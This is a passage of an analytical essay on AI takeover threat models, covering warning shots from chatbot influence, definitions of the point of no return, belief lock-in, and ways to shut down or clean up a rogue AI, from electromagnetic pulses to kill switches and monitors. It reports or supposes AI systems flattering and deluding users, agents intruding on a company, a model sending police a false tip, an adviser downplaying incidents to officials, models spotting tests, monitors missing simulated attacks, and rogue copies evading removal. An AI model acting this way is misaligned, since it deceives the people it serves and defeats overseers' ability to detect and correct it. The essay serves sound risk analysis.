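The other main warning about influence is a set of many separate tragedies. OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, mental health crises or violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. The allegations have not been proven in court.

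The eight states claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

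Those measures may well help the people in danger, but they treat the harm as happening to one vulnerable user at a time.

The states' legal claims rest on consumer protection and public nuisance, but the attorneys general seem to have broader concerns. Some of their demands would restrict AI models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) shows that the complaints also cover OpenAI's hacking agents. The states have put both kinds of incident before the courts together, but they present them as wrongs by a company rather than as stages of a takeover.

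| Condition | Hugging Face intrusion | April 2025 update | Delusion and self-harm cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see it | Within about two days | Within days | One family at a time |
| They trace it to AI | Yes, to OpenAI's agents | Yes, to one update | The courts have yet to decide |
| It alarms people able to act | Developers, regulators, senators | OpenAI | State attorneys general, OpenAI |
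| It points to the larger danger | Some witnesses and developers thought so | Few people thought so | Mostly treated as consumer safety |
| It comes before the point of no return | Apparently | Apparently | Apparently |

### Why influence causes less alarm about control

Influence has caused at least as much alarm in general as the intrusions have. It has led to far more lawsuits, several of them over deaths. But no known case of influence has led a developer to pause frontier training, and most officials have not treated these cases as evidence that people might lose control of AI. There are three plausible explanations for this.

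The simplest explanation is that the chatbot cases suggest a smaller future danger, and it has some merit. Agents that break into a company have gained a little of the power that a takeover requires, whereas a chatbot that confirms someone's delusions has usually gained nothing, and the deluded person often loses whatever influence he had over others. The harm done so far can't explain why the chatbots caused less alarm, because the Hugging Face intrusion killed nobody and the chatbot lawsuits allege suicides.

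That assessment is fair for the delusion cases but fits the April 2025 update less well. The update gave nobody power either, but it showed that an accident in training can affect the judgement of a whole population of users, which is the kind of reach a takeover by influence would need.

Perhaps the harm in the delusion cases is too spread out to serve as a warning. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that people tend not to act until a single event forces them to. Its author, for example, had known for some time that his diet was unhealthy but changed it only after a blood test. The Hugging Face incident was a single event of that kind, with dates, a victim and a number of agents. The delusion cases have come out over many months, each with its own medical history and dispute about the cause.

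The April 2025 update is a rough test of this explanation because its effects came all at once. If the only obstacle to alarm about control were that harm is usually spread out, the update should have caused such alarm. People responded very quickly, but they treated it only as a product fault. Whether harm is spread out therefore seems to better explain how quickly people react than what they conclude. The test is imperfect because the update did little proven harm in its three days.

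The remaining explanation is that people can attribute each case to the user's own choice. Nobody at Hugging Face agreed to let the agents in, but a person who comes to believe something after months with a chatbot opened the app himself, typed the questions and could have stopped at any time. Even the people affected may defend the product. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, users' protests led the company to bring it back.

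Two facts support this explanation. The states' lawsuits concentrate on children, whom the law does not hold fully responsible for their choices. People also treat deception by an AI as a loss of control when its target never chose to talk to an AI. In October 2026, for example, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* lists this alongside attempts to get into government sites, although the tip was an attempt to influence people, not to seize machines.

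User choice seems the most important of the three, though the smaller apparent danger of the delusion cases also matters. This makes warning shots less reliable for an influence-based takeover, where the people who matter most would be ministers, judges and executives. These are competent adults who chose their assistants, and few of them would sue. If officials take influence seriously only when it harms a child or deceives a stranger, they are likely to overlook it in the cases where it could transfer power.

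### Whether influence could blunt a physical warning

An AI system could weaken a warning shot without hiding the incident. Suppose a minister hears that AI agents have broken into a water company and asks her AI assistant whether this is serious. The assistant tells her that the cause was a configuration error and that engineers have fixed it. Both statements are true, and she moves on. She knows that AI agents were responsible, but she isn't alarmed and doesn't see the incident as a sign of a larger danger.

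Lower chances of success at these two stages can more than halve the chance that an incident works as a warning shot. If each of the five conditions has an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones have been, the chance of meeting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If influence lowers the chances for the third and fourth conditions to 50%, the chance of meeting all five falls to 0.8³ × 0.5², or about 13%. Over three independent incidents, the chance that at least one works as a warning shot would fall from about 70% to 34%.

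These numbers are invented, and real incidents would not be independent. If the same officials consult the same assistant each time, they will tend to dismiss every incident for the same reason, so a second or third warning would help less than it does in the calculation.

Nothing suggests that this happened in 2026. The senators who resisted a pause worried about China. Hawley distrusted the executives who warned of catastrophe partly because they also supported measures that he said would exempt their companies from antitrust law and let them help write their own rules. People gave reasons like these long before they had AI assistants. AI also strengthened the warning by helping Hugging Face detect and reconstruct the intrusion.

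Investigators can use a model to read transcripts, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the model played down what it found, the public might get a report that understates a serious incident, even if the investigators did their best.

Governments and developers could protect themselves by deciding in advance which kinds of incident should trigger a pause, and for how long. A minister's assistant could still tell her that the latest break-in was minor, but if she accepted this, she would have to explain why she was ignoring a rule she had already agreed to.

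## When a takeover can no longer be undone

A rule that triggers a pause is useful only while people can still pause. Writers disagree about when that ability ends, and their definitions can give dates that are years apart.

### Definitions of the point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it by much. That day can come before any AI system is in charge of anything. In one of his examples, a dangerous system still runs only on its developer's computers, but rivals will release their own before anyone can convince them of the danger. In another, fairly limited AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, which involves influence, persuasion tools have made everything so tribal that nobody can get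 governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control over AI systems as a situation where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its chapter on the subject covers systems that actively undermine control, but not passive loss, where people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both kinds and requires only that there is "no clear path to regaining control". This is a weaker condition than impossibility, since a path may exist that nobody has found.

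The scheme in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is based entirely on whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". Governments need a plan for regaining control in the first case, but they have to prevent the second from arising, because no plan will help afterwards. An incident can therefore be a catastrophic loss of control and still be reversible.

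In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill prefers Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of lock-in, under which a feature of society is locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. He thinks the common picture of lock-in, as a state that society cannot escape, misses some of the most important cases, in which the people in power could change course but never will.

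Lock-in can also start from a fairly weak position. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can expect to stay in power for only ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and concludes that the point of no return may come well before anyone has the technology to hold power permanently.

Different definitions can place the point of no return years apart. Suppose a country lets AI systems run its hospitals, its tax office and most of its army. In year 3, the companies that profit from this fund so many election campaigns that no law limiting this use of AI can pass. By year 6, returning the work to people would cost several years of national income. By year 9, too few people remember how to do it. Kokotajlo would probably choose year 3. The cost meets the threshold in the *International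 AI Safety Report 2026* in year 6, though the report's definition also requires that nobody controls the systems. Regaining control becomes impossible only in year 9. The date of lock-in depends on how confidently an observer in year 3 could have predicted the later events.

Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, which explains part of the disagreement. Kokotajlo's date marks when one small group loses its influence, but the public may keep its influence longer. He also acknowledges that influence may fade over several years, which would make any single date approximate.

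MacAskill's objection also applies to the point of no return. A parliament that could switch a system off but never will has not kept control in any useful sense. Still, saying that it never will is a prediction about people, and such predictions have been wrong before.

### Means, knowledge and will

People can undo a takeover only if they have the means to do it, they know they need to, and enough of them are willing to act together.

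Physical seizure seems to remove the means of undoing a takeover first, while influence seems to remove the knowledge and will to undo it and leave the means intact. When an AI system seizes a power grid, the engineers know it and badly want the grid back, but the controls no longer respond to them. When an AI adviser captures a parliament, members can still vote to cancel its contract that afternoon, but they don't because none of them, or too few, see a problem.

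This holds fairly well for the early stages, with exceptions. A hidden intruder such as Volt Typhoon keeps its victims unaware long before it takes anything from them. A seizure can also weaken the will to respond. Gruetzemacher's most drastic measure against a rogue AI system is to shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. A president who has the means to do this may reasonably refuse. Gruetzemacher argues that governments would be more willing to act if they had stockpiled food and medicine.

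More seriously, influence that lasts long enough can remove all three requirements for undoing a takeover. Gruetzemacher uses "slow capture" for a loss of control over years, in which critical sectors come to depend on AI while people lose skills and oversight weakens. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes a far later stage at which every country relies wholly on an automated military. AI systems could then trivially take over the world if they wanted to, without having to seize the weapons, because governments would already have handed them over.

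### Starving an AI system out

An AI system that has seized a data centre still needs electricity, and new chips when the old ones fail. Gruetzemacher lists five things that advanced AI depends on: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. He thinks a system would need all five to function globally, though some of them might be enough to sustain it in one region. As long as people run the power stations and repair the machines, they can refuse to do that work.

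How quickly people could stop an AI system by refusing to supply it depends on what they withhold. A data centre without power stops once its backup supply runs out, but one without spare parts declines slowly. If a tenth of its working chips failed each year (an invented rate) and nobody replaced them, 59% would still work after five years. Withholding spare parts alone would probably take years to stop the system, and it could use that time to try to replace its human workers.

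In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes that a takeover would succeed once an AI population could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Its robots would mine quartz, make chips and maintain power stations. People can weaken AI systems by withholding their labour only while those systems lose machines faster than they can replace them. After that, people can no longer win this way, because the systems grow stronger the longer people wait.

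#### How soon that might happen

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree widely about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

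Lee's view is based partly on the small robots that travel along pavements to deliver lunch. Six years ago they worked well, needed no major hardware breakthrough and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Humanoid robots are much harder to build. Lee thinks they lack the dexterity of a human hand, and that robots that go back to the factory every week can't sustain an economy. He also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because much of the knowledge exists only in workers' heads.

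Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She thinks software limits today's robots more than their bodies do. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, points out that the incentive to automate chip factories is much stronger than the incentive to automate lunch deliveries. That makes Lee's example of delivery robots a weaker guide to the chip industry, though not to the mines and cable networks that the industry also needs.

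People could lose much of their leverage sooner. Cotra and Lee also discuss a society in which AI makes all the high-level decisions and directs human workers, who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. He believes it would take tens of millions of workers, because somebody has to be on site when a machine breaks down, for example at a mine in Chile. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough. Lee hopes people wouldn't accept such an arrangement.

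Whether workers would shut down an AI system that needs their labour depends on its influence over them. Ten million workers can shut it down if they stop together, but not if it has persuaded most of them to continue. In *Import AI 462*, Clark treats progress towards self-sustaining AI as an implicit measure of the leverage people are losing. This is a good measure of people's ability to stop an AI system, but it would show no change if the workers were still essential and no longer wanted to strike.

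### How a false belief can lock in

People who believe something false usually encounter evidence against it eventually. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how a feedback loop between an AI system and its users could make that evidence too weak to change their minds, even if the system never lies and has no aims of its own.

In their mathematical model, one AI adviser and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each user makes a new measurement with some random error. The adviser combines the users' beliefs with its own evidence and broadcasts the result. The users treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already contains their opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The adviser then learns the inflated beliefs and broadcasts them again.

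Two numbers describe how much the parties trust each other. The adviser gives each user's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the adviser's stated confidence a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the confidence at face value. Confidence that travels from the adviser to the users and back is multiplied by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

because each user takes on a share λ₂ of it, and the adviser then adds up a share λ₁ from each of the N − 1 users. If the product is below 1, the echo fades and the measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially, while the evidence from measurements grows only in proportion to time. Early errors then outweigh anything the users measure later. Qiu and colleagues prove that in this case the probability of settling on the truth is zero.

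With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Ten trips round the loop multiply the echoed confidence by 4¹⁰, or about a million, while each user makes only 20 new measurements. With both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, and the echoed confidence shrinks toward zero.

Having millions of users doesn't make lock-in certain, because lock-in also depends on how trust changes with the size of the group. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the adviser averages its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂. Beliefs then lock in only if people trust the adviser more than themselves.

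The lock-in is also less permanent than it sounds. If the users lowered λ₂ until the product fell below 1, the echo would fade and their measurements would gradually correct them. The model rules this out only because it keeps λ₂ fixed. Real users could lower it, but they would have little reason to. They would be very confident, and the adviser would keep agreeing with them, so they would not know there was an error to correct.

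#### What the simulations and chat records add

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, hold opinions on each of four topics from r/ChangeMyView and repeatedly consult an "authority", the same model with access to all the copies' opinions. On every topic, opinions converged towards one end of a scale from 0 to 1. When the topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court, opinions began in two camps with an average near the middle and ended tightly clustered around 0.9.

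This shows that the loop can work with arguments as well as numbers, but it is weak evidence about people. The researchers told the agents to consult the authority and specified how much to trust it, and the agents never received new evidence about the topic. A hundred copies of one model may also agree more easily than a hundred people.

The researchers analysed 837,989 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT, and measured the variety of ideas in what users wrote about morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with the older GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downwards after all three of the switches to a newer model version that they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the effects were statistically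 significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this finding preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Users might have brought different tasks to a new version, for example. What people type into a chatbot is also a poor record of what they believe, and their beliefs can become more alike because they have learned something true. The chat records are therefore consistent with a feedback loop, but they don't establish that one exists or that it is strong enough to lock in false beliefs.

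### A minority is enough

An AI system can prevent a reversal without convincing a whole population. Suppose a constitution requires a two-thirds vote in a 100-member parliament to take powers back from an AI system. The measure needs 67 votes, so the system can block it by capturing 34 members, even if the other 66 fully understand the danger. If 20 members would have opposed the measure anyway, the system needs to capture only 14 more.

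The 34 don't have to like the AI system, since a member who thinks the matter needs another year of study has the same effect on the result as one who admires the system. Gruetzemacher considers it a loss of control in itself when people can't collectively decide to shut AI systems off, even if every off switch still works.

A two-thirds rule can also protect people, since 34 sceptics could have stopped the handover of powers if it had required 67 votes. The worst arrangement requires 51 votes to hand power over and 67 to take it back, because a temporary majority can then make a mistake that even a majority of 66 can't correct.

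### Whether there is time to act

A slow takeover seems to give people longer to respond, but it may also take them longer to notice. The margin is the time left over:

margin = time to the point of no return − (time to detect + time to attribute + time to respond)

People succeed if the margin is positive. Two invented cases show why speed alone doesn't determine whether they succeed. In one, an intrusion becomes irreversible in 10 days, while in the other, an influence campaign takes 72 months to become irreversible.

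| | Intrusion | Influence campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the point of no return | 10 days | 72 months |
| Time to detect | 3 days | 48 months |
| Time to attribute | 4 days | 18 months |
| Time to respond | 5 days | 12 months |
| Total time needed | 12 days | 78 months |
| Margin | −2 days | −6 months |

Both responses come too late, even though the people facing the influence campaign had six years, about 200 times as long as those facing the intrusion.

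Faster detection would help more against the influence campaign than against the intrusion, because detection takes up more than 60% of the time needed for the campaign but only a quarter of the time needed for the intrusion. If detection took a quarter less time in both cases, the campaign's margin would rise to +6 months, while the intrusion's would still be negative, at −1.25 days.

Adding up the three delays assumes that people finish each step before starting the next, but they often don't have to when responding to an intrusion. Hugging Face cut off its attackers a week before it learned whose they were. Without the four days for attribution, responding to the intrusion takes only 8 days and the margin becomes +2 days. Skipping attribution would also raise the calculated margin for the influence campaign to +12 months. But a government that doesn't know why its citizens' opinions have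 shifted can hardly choose a remedy, and it might suppress a healthy change of mind.

The deadline for reversing a takeover can also move. An AI system that notices investigators closing in may act early, leaving no time to stop it. Drift involves no plan that could be sped up, but it continues while people investigate.

In practice, nobody would know that the deadline was 72 months. People could have time to spare and waste it because they thought they had longer, or give up with a year still left.

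### Control that nobody has tried to use

People may not be able to tell that they have lost control until they try to use it. A parliament that has accepted every draft from its AI adviser for ten years may still be able to refuse one, or it may have lost the staff who could write an alternative. The two cases look the same from outside. Similarly, a bank can be insolvent for months while still paying every withdrawal, and its customers find out only when they all try to withdraw their money at once.

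The claim is persuasive for full control, which people rarely exercise, but they can test parts of that control. A ministry can do without its AI system for a day and see which services stop. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one, so a small test may fail while larger remedies still work.

If officials switch an AI system off in a planned exercise, they show that the switch works, but not much about whether they would use it in a crisis with their AI adviser warning against it. The system might also recognise the exercise as a test and cooperate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models already regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests.

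People therefore learn more from a failed test than from a passed one, provided the failure comes early enough for them to respond. In the invented influence campaign, a test every two years that reliably exposed the problem would cut the time to detection from 48 months to at most 24, leaving a margin of at least 18 months. If people first tried to use their powers in the fifth year, they would have at most two years left when they discovered the loss, but would need two and a half to find the cause and respond.

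## What it takes to undo each kind of takeover

If an AI system has seized only a few machines, ordinary methods may be enough to undo the takeover. Hugging Face stopped its intruders by cutting off their access, and an electricity company can disconnect a single data centre. These methods work much less well once copies of the system are running in many countries, on machines whose owners don't know the copies are there.

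### Stopping an AI system that has spread worldwide

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools as ways to fight a rogue AI. He assumed that the AI posed an imminent, catastrophic threat, and he considered only measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. He therefore left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, so his findings apply to the worst cases.

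#### Electromagnetic pulse

Nuclear warheads that explode in space produce an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. The voltages can disrupt or destroy computers, communications and power equipment. The aim of detonating the warheads would be to destroy the hardware the AI system runs on.

Nobody knows how much hardware a pulse would destroy, and Vermeer thinks the only way to find out may be to set one off. The pulse is strong only over a fairly small area beneath each explosion. Vermeer estimates it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States at more than three-quarters of peak strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may have similar protection.

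An electromagnetic pulse could leave many of the AI system's computers intact while cutting off people's electricity, because the power grid is more exposed than the computers are. The AI system would also suffer if its data centres lost power. The attack would look like a first strike to other nuclear states, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse makes sense only if it would hurt the AI system more than it hurt people's ability to keep fighting, and he doubts that all the necessary conditions could be met.

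#### Internet shutdown

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI system from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its copies. The companies that run the internet's main networks could stop telling other networks how to reach them. The operators of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could turn off its central servers. Workers could disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the cables that cross the oceans.

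The domain name system looks like the easiest target. Twelve organisations run its central servers. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other computers keep copies of its records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after those servers shut down. An AI system could also bypass the domain name system by using numerical addresses.

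Physical disconnection would be harder to get around, but much harder to carry out. The world has over 1,000 internet exchanges and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private connections and satellites would still carry some of the rest.

Banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the control systems of factories and utilities all depend on the internet, so a long internet shutdown would do serious harm. The shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise that work without the internet.

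#### AI against AI

Vermeer considers two kinds of specialised AI tool. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them.

He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but neither exists yet. A hunter kept under tight control might lose to an opponent without such limits, but giving it more freedom might let it escape control too. Its owners could give it whole data centres, an important advantage over a rogue system that had to steal computing power wherever it could. A built-in off switch would make the vermin easier to clean up afterwards, but the rogue system might find the switch and use it first.

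Vermeer suggests combining the measures, for example by sending in the AI tools first, then shutting down the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. But the measures could interfere with each other. A shutdown would stop the tools from reaching the remaining copies, and a pulse might destroy the data centres the tools were running on.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to reliably stop a rogue system once it has spread around the world, which makes prevention more important. He also recommends that governments plan together before any crisis, so that they could all cut power to the data centres on their own territory at the same time. This would do far less damage than a nuclear pulse.

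### What companies could switch off in 2026

No single switch can turn off a powerful AI system that runs on many computers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explained in September 2026. Companies are instead developing ways to detect suspicious agents, stop them and take away the resources they need.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI introduced a rule for alerts from the AI system that monitors its agents' reasoning. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In May and June 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's staff saw worrying behaviour and let the tests continue. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the half-hour wait.

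MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says this works even if the agent tries to evade it.

A shutdown switch is useful only if something triggers it. In one of Anthropic's tests, automated monitors had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. They caught eight attacks every time, 12 between one and nine times each, and 20 never, so a single attempt would catch between 23% and 47% of the attacks on average. A fast shutdown procedure would not have stopped the 20 attacks that the monitors never detected. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the figures may not apply to ordinary misbehaviour.

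All these switches depend on a company controlling the agents' machines or credentials, so none would stop a copy running on stolen servers abroad. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid licence, which could stop a system wherever it was running. But Axios notes that countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into all of those chips, and that existing versions are not secure enough against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Chips already sold without the mechanism would also keep working.

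### How complete a clean-up can be

The history of Conficker, a worm that spread through Windows computers from November 2008, suggests that containing a program is much easier than getting rid of it. Infected machines looked for instructions at 250 new internet addresses every day. The attackers needed to register only one, while the defenders had to block or register all 250. The attackers later raised the number to 50,000 a day.

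Software companies, internet registries and researchers formed a group that mostly cut the Conficker worm off from its makers. The group redirected infected machines to servers that only recorded their connections. The containment effort lasted nearly a year, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010).

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used those records to show that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the defenders took over the addresses. Microsoft had released a fix before the worm appeared, and the attackers had long since abandoned the worm. Infections fell by 37% a year in the median country, about 23% in the slowest countries and over 50% in the fastest.

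Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean their machines, but infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than use of the vulnerable versions of Windows, so the owners of infected machines seem to have been slower than average to replace them. CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* quotes Asghari as saying of the remaining users that "they might remain infected forever".

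If infections fell by 37% a year, a million would take about 30 years to fall to one. This matters because an AI system that can copy itself might spread again from a single surviving copy.

A rogue AI system would be easier to remove than Conficker in some ways and harder in others. Providers had little reason to hurry, since the worm no longer did anything, whereas governments would make a far greater effort against a dangerous AI system. Running a large AI model also takes much more powerful hardware than an old home computer. But a dormant copy needs only storage space, and unlike Conficker, a rogue AI system would still be trying to survive. Defenders could plausibly contain such a system within a year, but it would probably take them much longer to be confident that they had deleted every copy.

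Since 2005, Finland has had a national system for notifying owners and cleaning infected machines, and Asghari and colleagues credit this long effort for the country's consistently low infection rates. A system that already works when an outbreak begins should help more than one that starts afterwards, though one country can't prove this, and the study found that a country's level of digital development and its rate of software piracy also matter.

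### How long persuasion lasts

Unlike computer worms, some changes in belief fade on their own. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in one of their experiments a month after they had talked with GPT-4o about politics. Between 36% and 42% of the conversations' immediate effect remained.

In later research with a longer follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues collected new opinion ratings in September 2026 from 2,782 people, most of whom had talked with a persuader about ten months earlier. The AI models had moved these people's opinions by 12.9 points, but only 1.9 points remained, or about 14%. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, after four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to donate.

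*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found much less decay. American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, while a comparison group talked with the model about a neutral topic. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and participants knew they were talking to an AI.

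In the first experiment, which had about 760 believers, the conversation with the model reduced belief in the theory by 21%, compared with 1% in the comparison group. More than a quarter of those who argued with the model ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. The reduction had not changed significantly after ten days or two months. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up, but most of the effect would have remained even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs.

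The kind of belief may explain this contrast. A person who learns that his main evidence is wrong can't easily go back to relying on it, whereas someone who hears 30 facts in favour of a policy may forget most of them. If so, corrections may last longer than ordinary persuasion, which would help people undo AI influence. The different follow-up periods don't explain the contrast, since more of the conspiracy effect remained after two months than of the political effect after one. But nobody has tested the belief explanation directly, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

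### Why one conversation is a poor guide to years of them

These studies measure what happens after the persuasion stops, but a person who uses an assistant every day is influenced again before the earlier influence has faded.

Suppose an assistant shifts its user's opinion by only 0.1 points a day, and 40% of any shift remains after 30 days, roughly as in the 2025 follow-up. If the shift fades at a constant rate, about 97% of it remains from one day to the next. The total grows until the amount that fades each day equals the amount added:

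total = 0.1/(1 − 0.97) ≈ 3.3 points

This is 33 times the effect of a single day. Researchers would need about 980,000 people in each of two groups to detect one day's shift of 0.1 points, so no ordinary experiment would find it.

By the same calculation, if the user gave up the assistant, his opinion would be only 1.3 points from where it started after one month, and about 0.2 points after three. People could then undo years of influence by switching off their assistants for about three months.

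That is probably too optimistic. If persuasion always faded at this constant rate, only about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months, but the 2026 follow-up found 14%. The two studies used different models and issues, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Part of the effect seems to last much longer than the rest. If 14% of each daily shift never faded, the lasting shifts would add up to about 5 points a year. Given the follow-up's statistical uncertainty, the total could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points a year, and opinions can't keep moving forever. Still, the lasting part could eventually matter more than the part that fades.

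Long exposure may change people's lives as well as their opinions. Someone who has held a view for five years may have chosen friends, a newspaper and a career that fit it, and these will keep reinforcing the view after the assistant is gone. No experiment has followed people long enough to measure this. Hackenburg and colleagues say only that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk with AI.

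### What happened after long exposure to past regimes

Germany has twice had a government that controlled much of what people heard for years and then disappeared. These two cases can give a rough upper estimate of how long beliefs might outlast an AI system that had shaped them.

#### East German attitudes to the state

Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, studied how 45 years of division had affected Germans' views about the role of government. In 1997 and 2002, a large household survey asked whether the state or private individuals and organisations should provide financial security for people such as the unemployed, the sick and the old. East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, even after the researchers controlled for income and other economic circumstances. The gap was larger among older East Germans, who had lived under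 communism for longer.

The gap was also shrinking, and the researchers calculated that it would close in 20 to 40 years. About a third of the change came from older people dying and younger people reaching adulthood, and the rest from people changing their minds.

Some of the gap may predate communism. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) show in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* that the two regions already differed before Germany was divided. For example, the future East had a larger working class. Roughly a fifth of East Germany's population also left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left probably liked the regime less than those who stayed.

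East Germans experienced communism as well as hearing about it. The state provided their jobs and pensions, and some may have thought this arrangement worked better for them. This process differs from persuasion, but it resembles what would happen to people who had relied on AI systems to run their services for decades.

#### Schooling under the Nazis

In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth used surveys of about 5,300 people from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans who grew up under Nazi rule, when schools and the Hitler Youth taught antisemitism, with those born earlier or later. Committed antisemites, who gave extreme answers to several questions about Jews, were two to three times as common in that generation as in the whole population. The difference remained after more than fifty years of democracy, during which the state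 opposed those beliefs.

Age alone doesn't explain the result, because people born before that generation were less antisemitic even though they were older. But indoctrination worked best in districts where antisemitic parties had done well before 1914, so it seems to have strengthened existing prejudice more than it created new prejudice. Even in the generation most affected, committed antisemites were a minority.

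#### How far the comparison goes

Beliefs shaped by an AI assistant in a free country should be easier to change than those shaped by the two German regimes, which punished dissent and controlled schools, because the assistant competes with other sources of information. But its effects could last longer in some respects, because users choose the assistant and often trust it, whereas many East Germans distrusted their government's news and watched West German television. The German cases therefore give only a rough upper estimate of how long an assistant's influence would last.

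Germany also had outside help. The Allies occupied the country after 1945, and in 1990 East Germany joined a state that already had working courts, newspapers and schools. If people everywhere had used similar AI assistants, no unexposed country could provide replacements.

A society can regain control before everyone's beliefs recover. West Germany became a stable democracy while many of its citizens still held views they had learned under the Nazis. Similarly, defenders made the Conficker worm harmless while millions of machines were still infected. To undo an influence-based takeover, people would need enough votes and working institutions to take back decisions.

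### Attachment and dependence

People may want to keep an AI system even if they believe nothing false, because they are fond of it or cannot do their jobs without it. Correcting their beliefs would not remove either reason.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Some missed the way GPT-4o wrote, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and the company restored the model a few days later. He also promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

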